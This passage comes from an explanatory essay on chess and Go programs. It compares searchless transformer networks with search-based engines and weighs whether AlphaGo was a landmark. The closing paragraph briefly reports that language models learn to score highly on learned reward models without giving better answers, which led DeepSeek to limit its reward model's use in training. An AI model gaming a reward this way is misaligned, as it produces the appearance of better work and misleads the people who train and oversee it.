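Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how the chess program Stockfish evaluates moves. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15 billion examples. The trained network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without looking further ahead.

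The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2,299 against other programs. This may be because people resign lost games that a program would play on, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing won games, because many moves looked equally winning. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish confirm and choose the move when the top five moves all seemed certain to win.

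They also held a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero played both with and without search.

| Program | Without search, policy network | Without search, value network | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Ruoss and colleagues' own network scored 2,299. As in Go, learned judgement alone gives strong play, but even a short search adds a lot. Leela with 400 simulations is rated 440 points above its value network alone, which means an expected score of 93% against that network.

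How a program uses its search time also affects its strength. Stockfish was rated 2,711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, and 2,935 when it spent 1.5 seconds on the whole position, which is about the same total time.

These networks play without search, but they learned from its results. Stockfish searched for the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor to produce the training examples. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's policy network also learns to match the results of a search. Like AlphaGo's policy network, these networks can play without searching during a game because they learned much of what they need in training.

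Leela's developers were working on their own chess networks at the same time. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) write that they aimed for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues wanted to copy a search into a network. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's new networks beat theirs at a similar size and with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network as grandmaster-level without search. It reports a 5–0 result against a player rated above 2,100, which alone is weak evidence of that level because grandmasters are much stronger.

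A program with a good evaluation can also play well with little search. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (Hamara, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) estimates a rating of 2,593 for a program that looks six plies ahead and keeps only the most promising lines. However, the strongest programs, such as Stockfish and Leela, search much more. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their ratings on April 19, 2026 as 3,652 and 3,444, respectively.

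### Was AlphaGo a landmark?

In March 2026, Hassabis described the match against Lee Sedol as the start of the modern era in AI. He traced a line from it to AlphaProof, Gemini, AlphaEvolve (which searches for better computer code) and AlphaFold 2 (which predicts the shapes of proteins). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued for a more modest view in 2018, stressing how much structure DeepMind had built into its Go programs and how different the closed world of a board game is from most real problems.

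AlphaTensor and AlphaProof are the best evidence for Hassabis's view. They combine a policy, a value function and a tree search much as AlphaZero does, and choose moves with versions of the same formula. They worked without an opponent and with far more possible moves than Go has. AlphaTensor also found new algorithms, so the method is useful beyond board games.

The link to AlphaFold 2 is much weaker. That program learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already measured, and it used neither self-play nor tree search. Hassabis writes that the win in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for science, which may explain why DeepMind began the project but doesn't mean that AlphaGo's method made it succeed. He also writes that Gemini's gold-medal result used an approach inspired by AlphaGo, but he doesn't explain what the two have in common.

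AlphaGo's main parts were not new either. Monte Carlo tree search dated from 2006, and Plaat notes that a neural network had learned Atari games from the screen image in 2013. He calls AlphaGo the culmination of decades of work by many researchers, but considers the last day of the Lee match an important date in the history of intelligence. Both judgements can be right, because combining known methods can be a major advance.

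Marcus's point about built-in structure also applies to the later programs. Google DeepMind (2022) wrote that AlphaTensor's task "significantly departs from traditional games" and required a special network, artificial practice problems and ways to exploit symmetry. AlphaProof needed a large amount of human mathematics before it could learn from its own attempts. R1-Zero is a partial counterexample. It improved greatly without tree search or a network designed for mathematics, but it started from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human text.

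His point about closed worlds has held up better. AlphaTensor, AlphaProof and R1-Zero all learned from results that a computer could check. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because language models learn to score highly on them without giving better answers. When they trained R1 to be helpful in general, they had no exact check, so they had to use a learned reward model. They included it in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because they found that longer use could cause the same problem.
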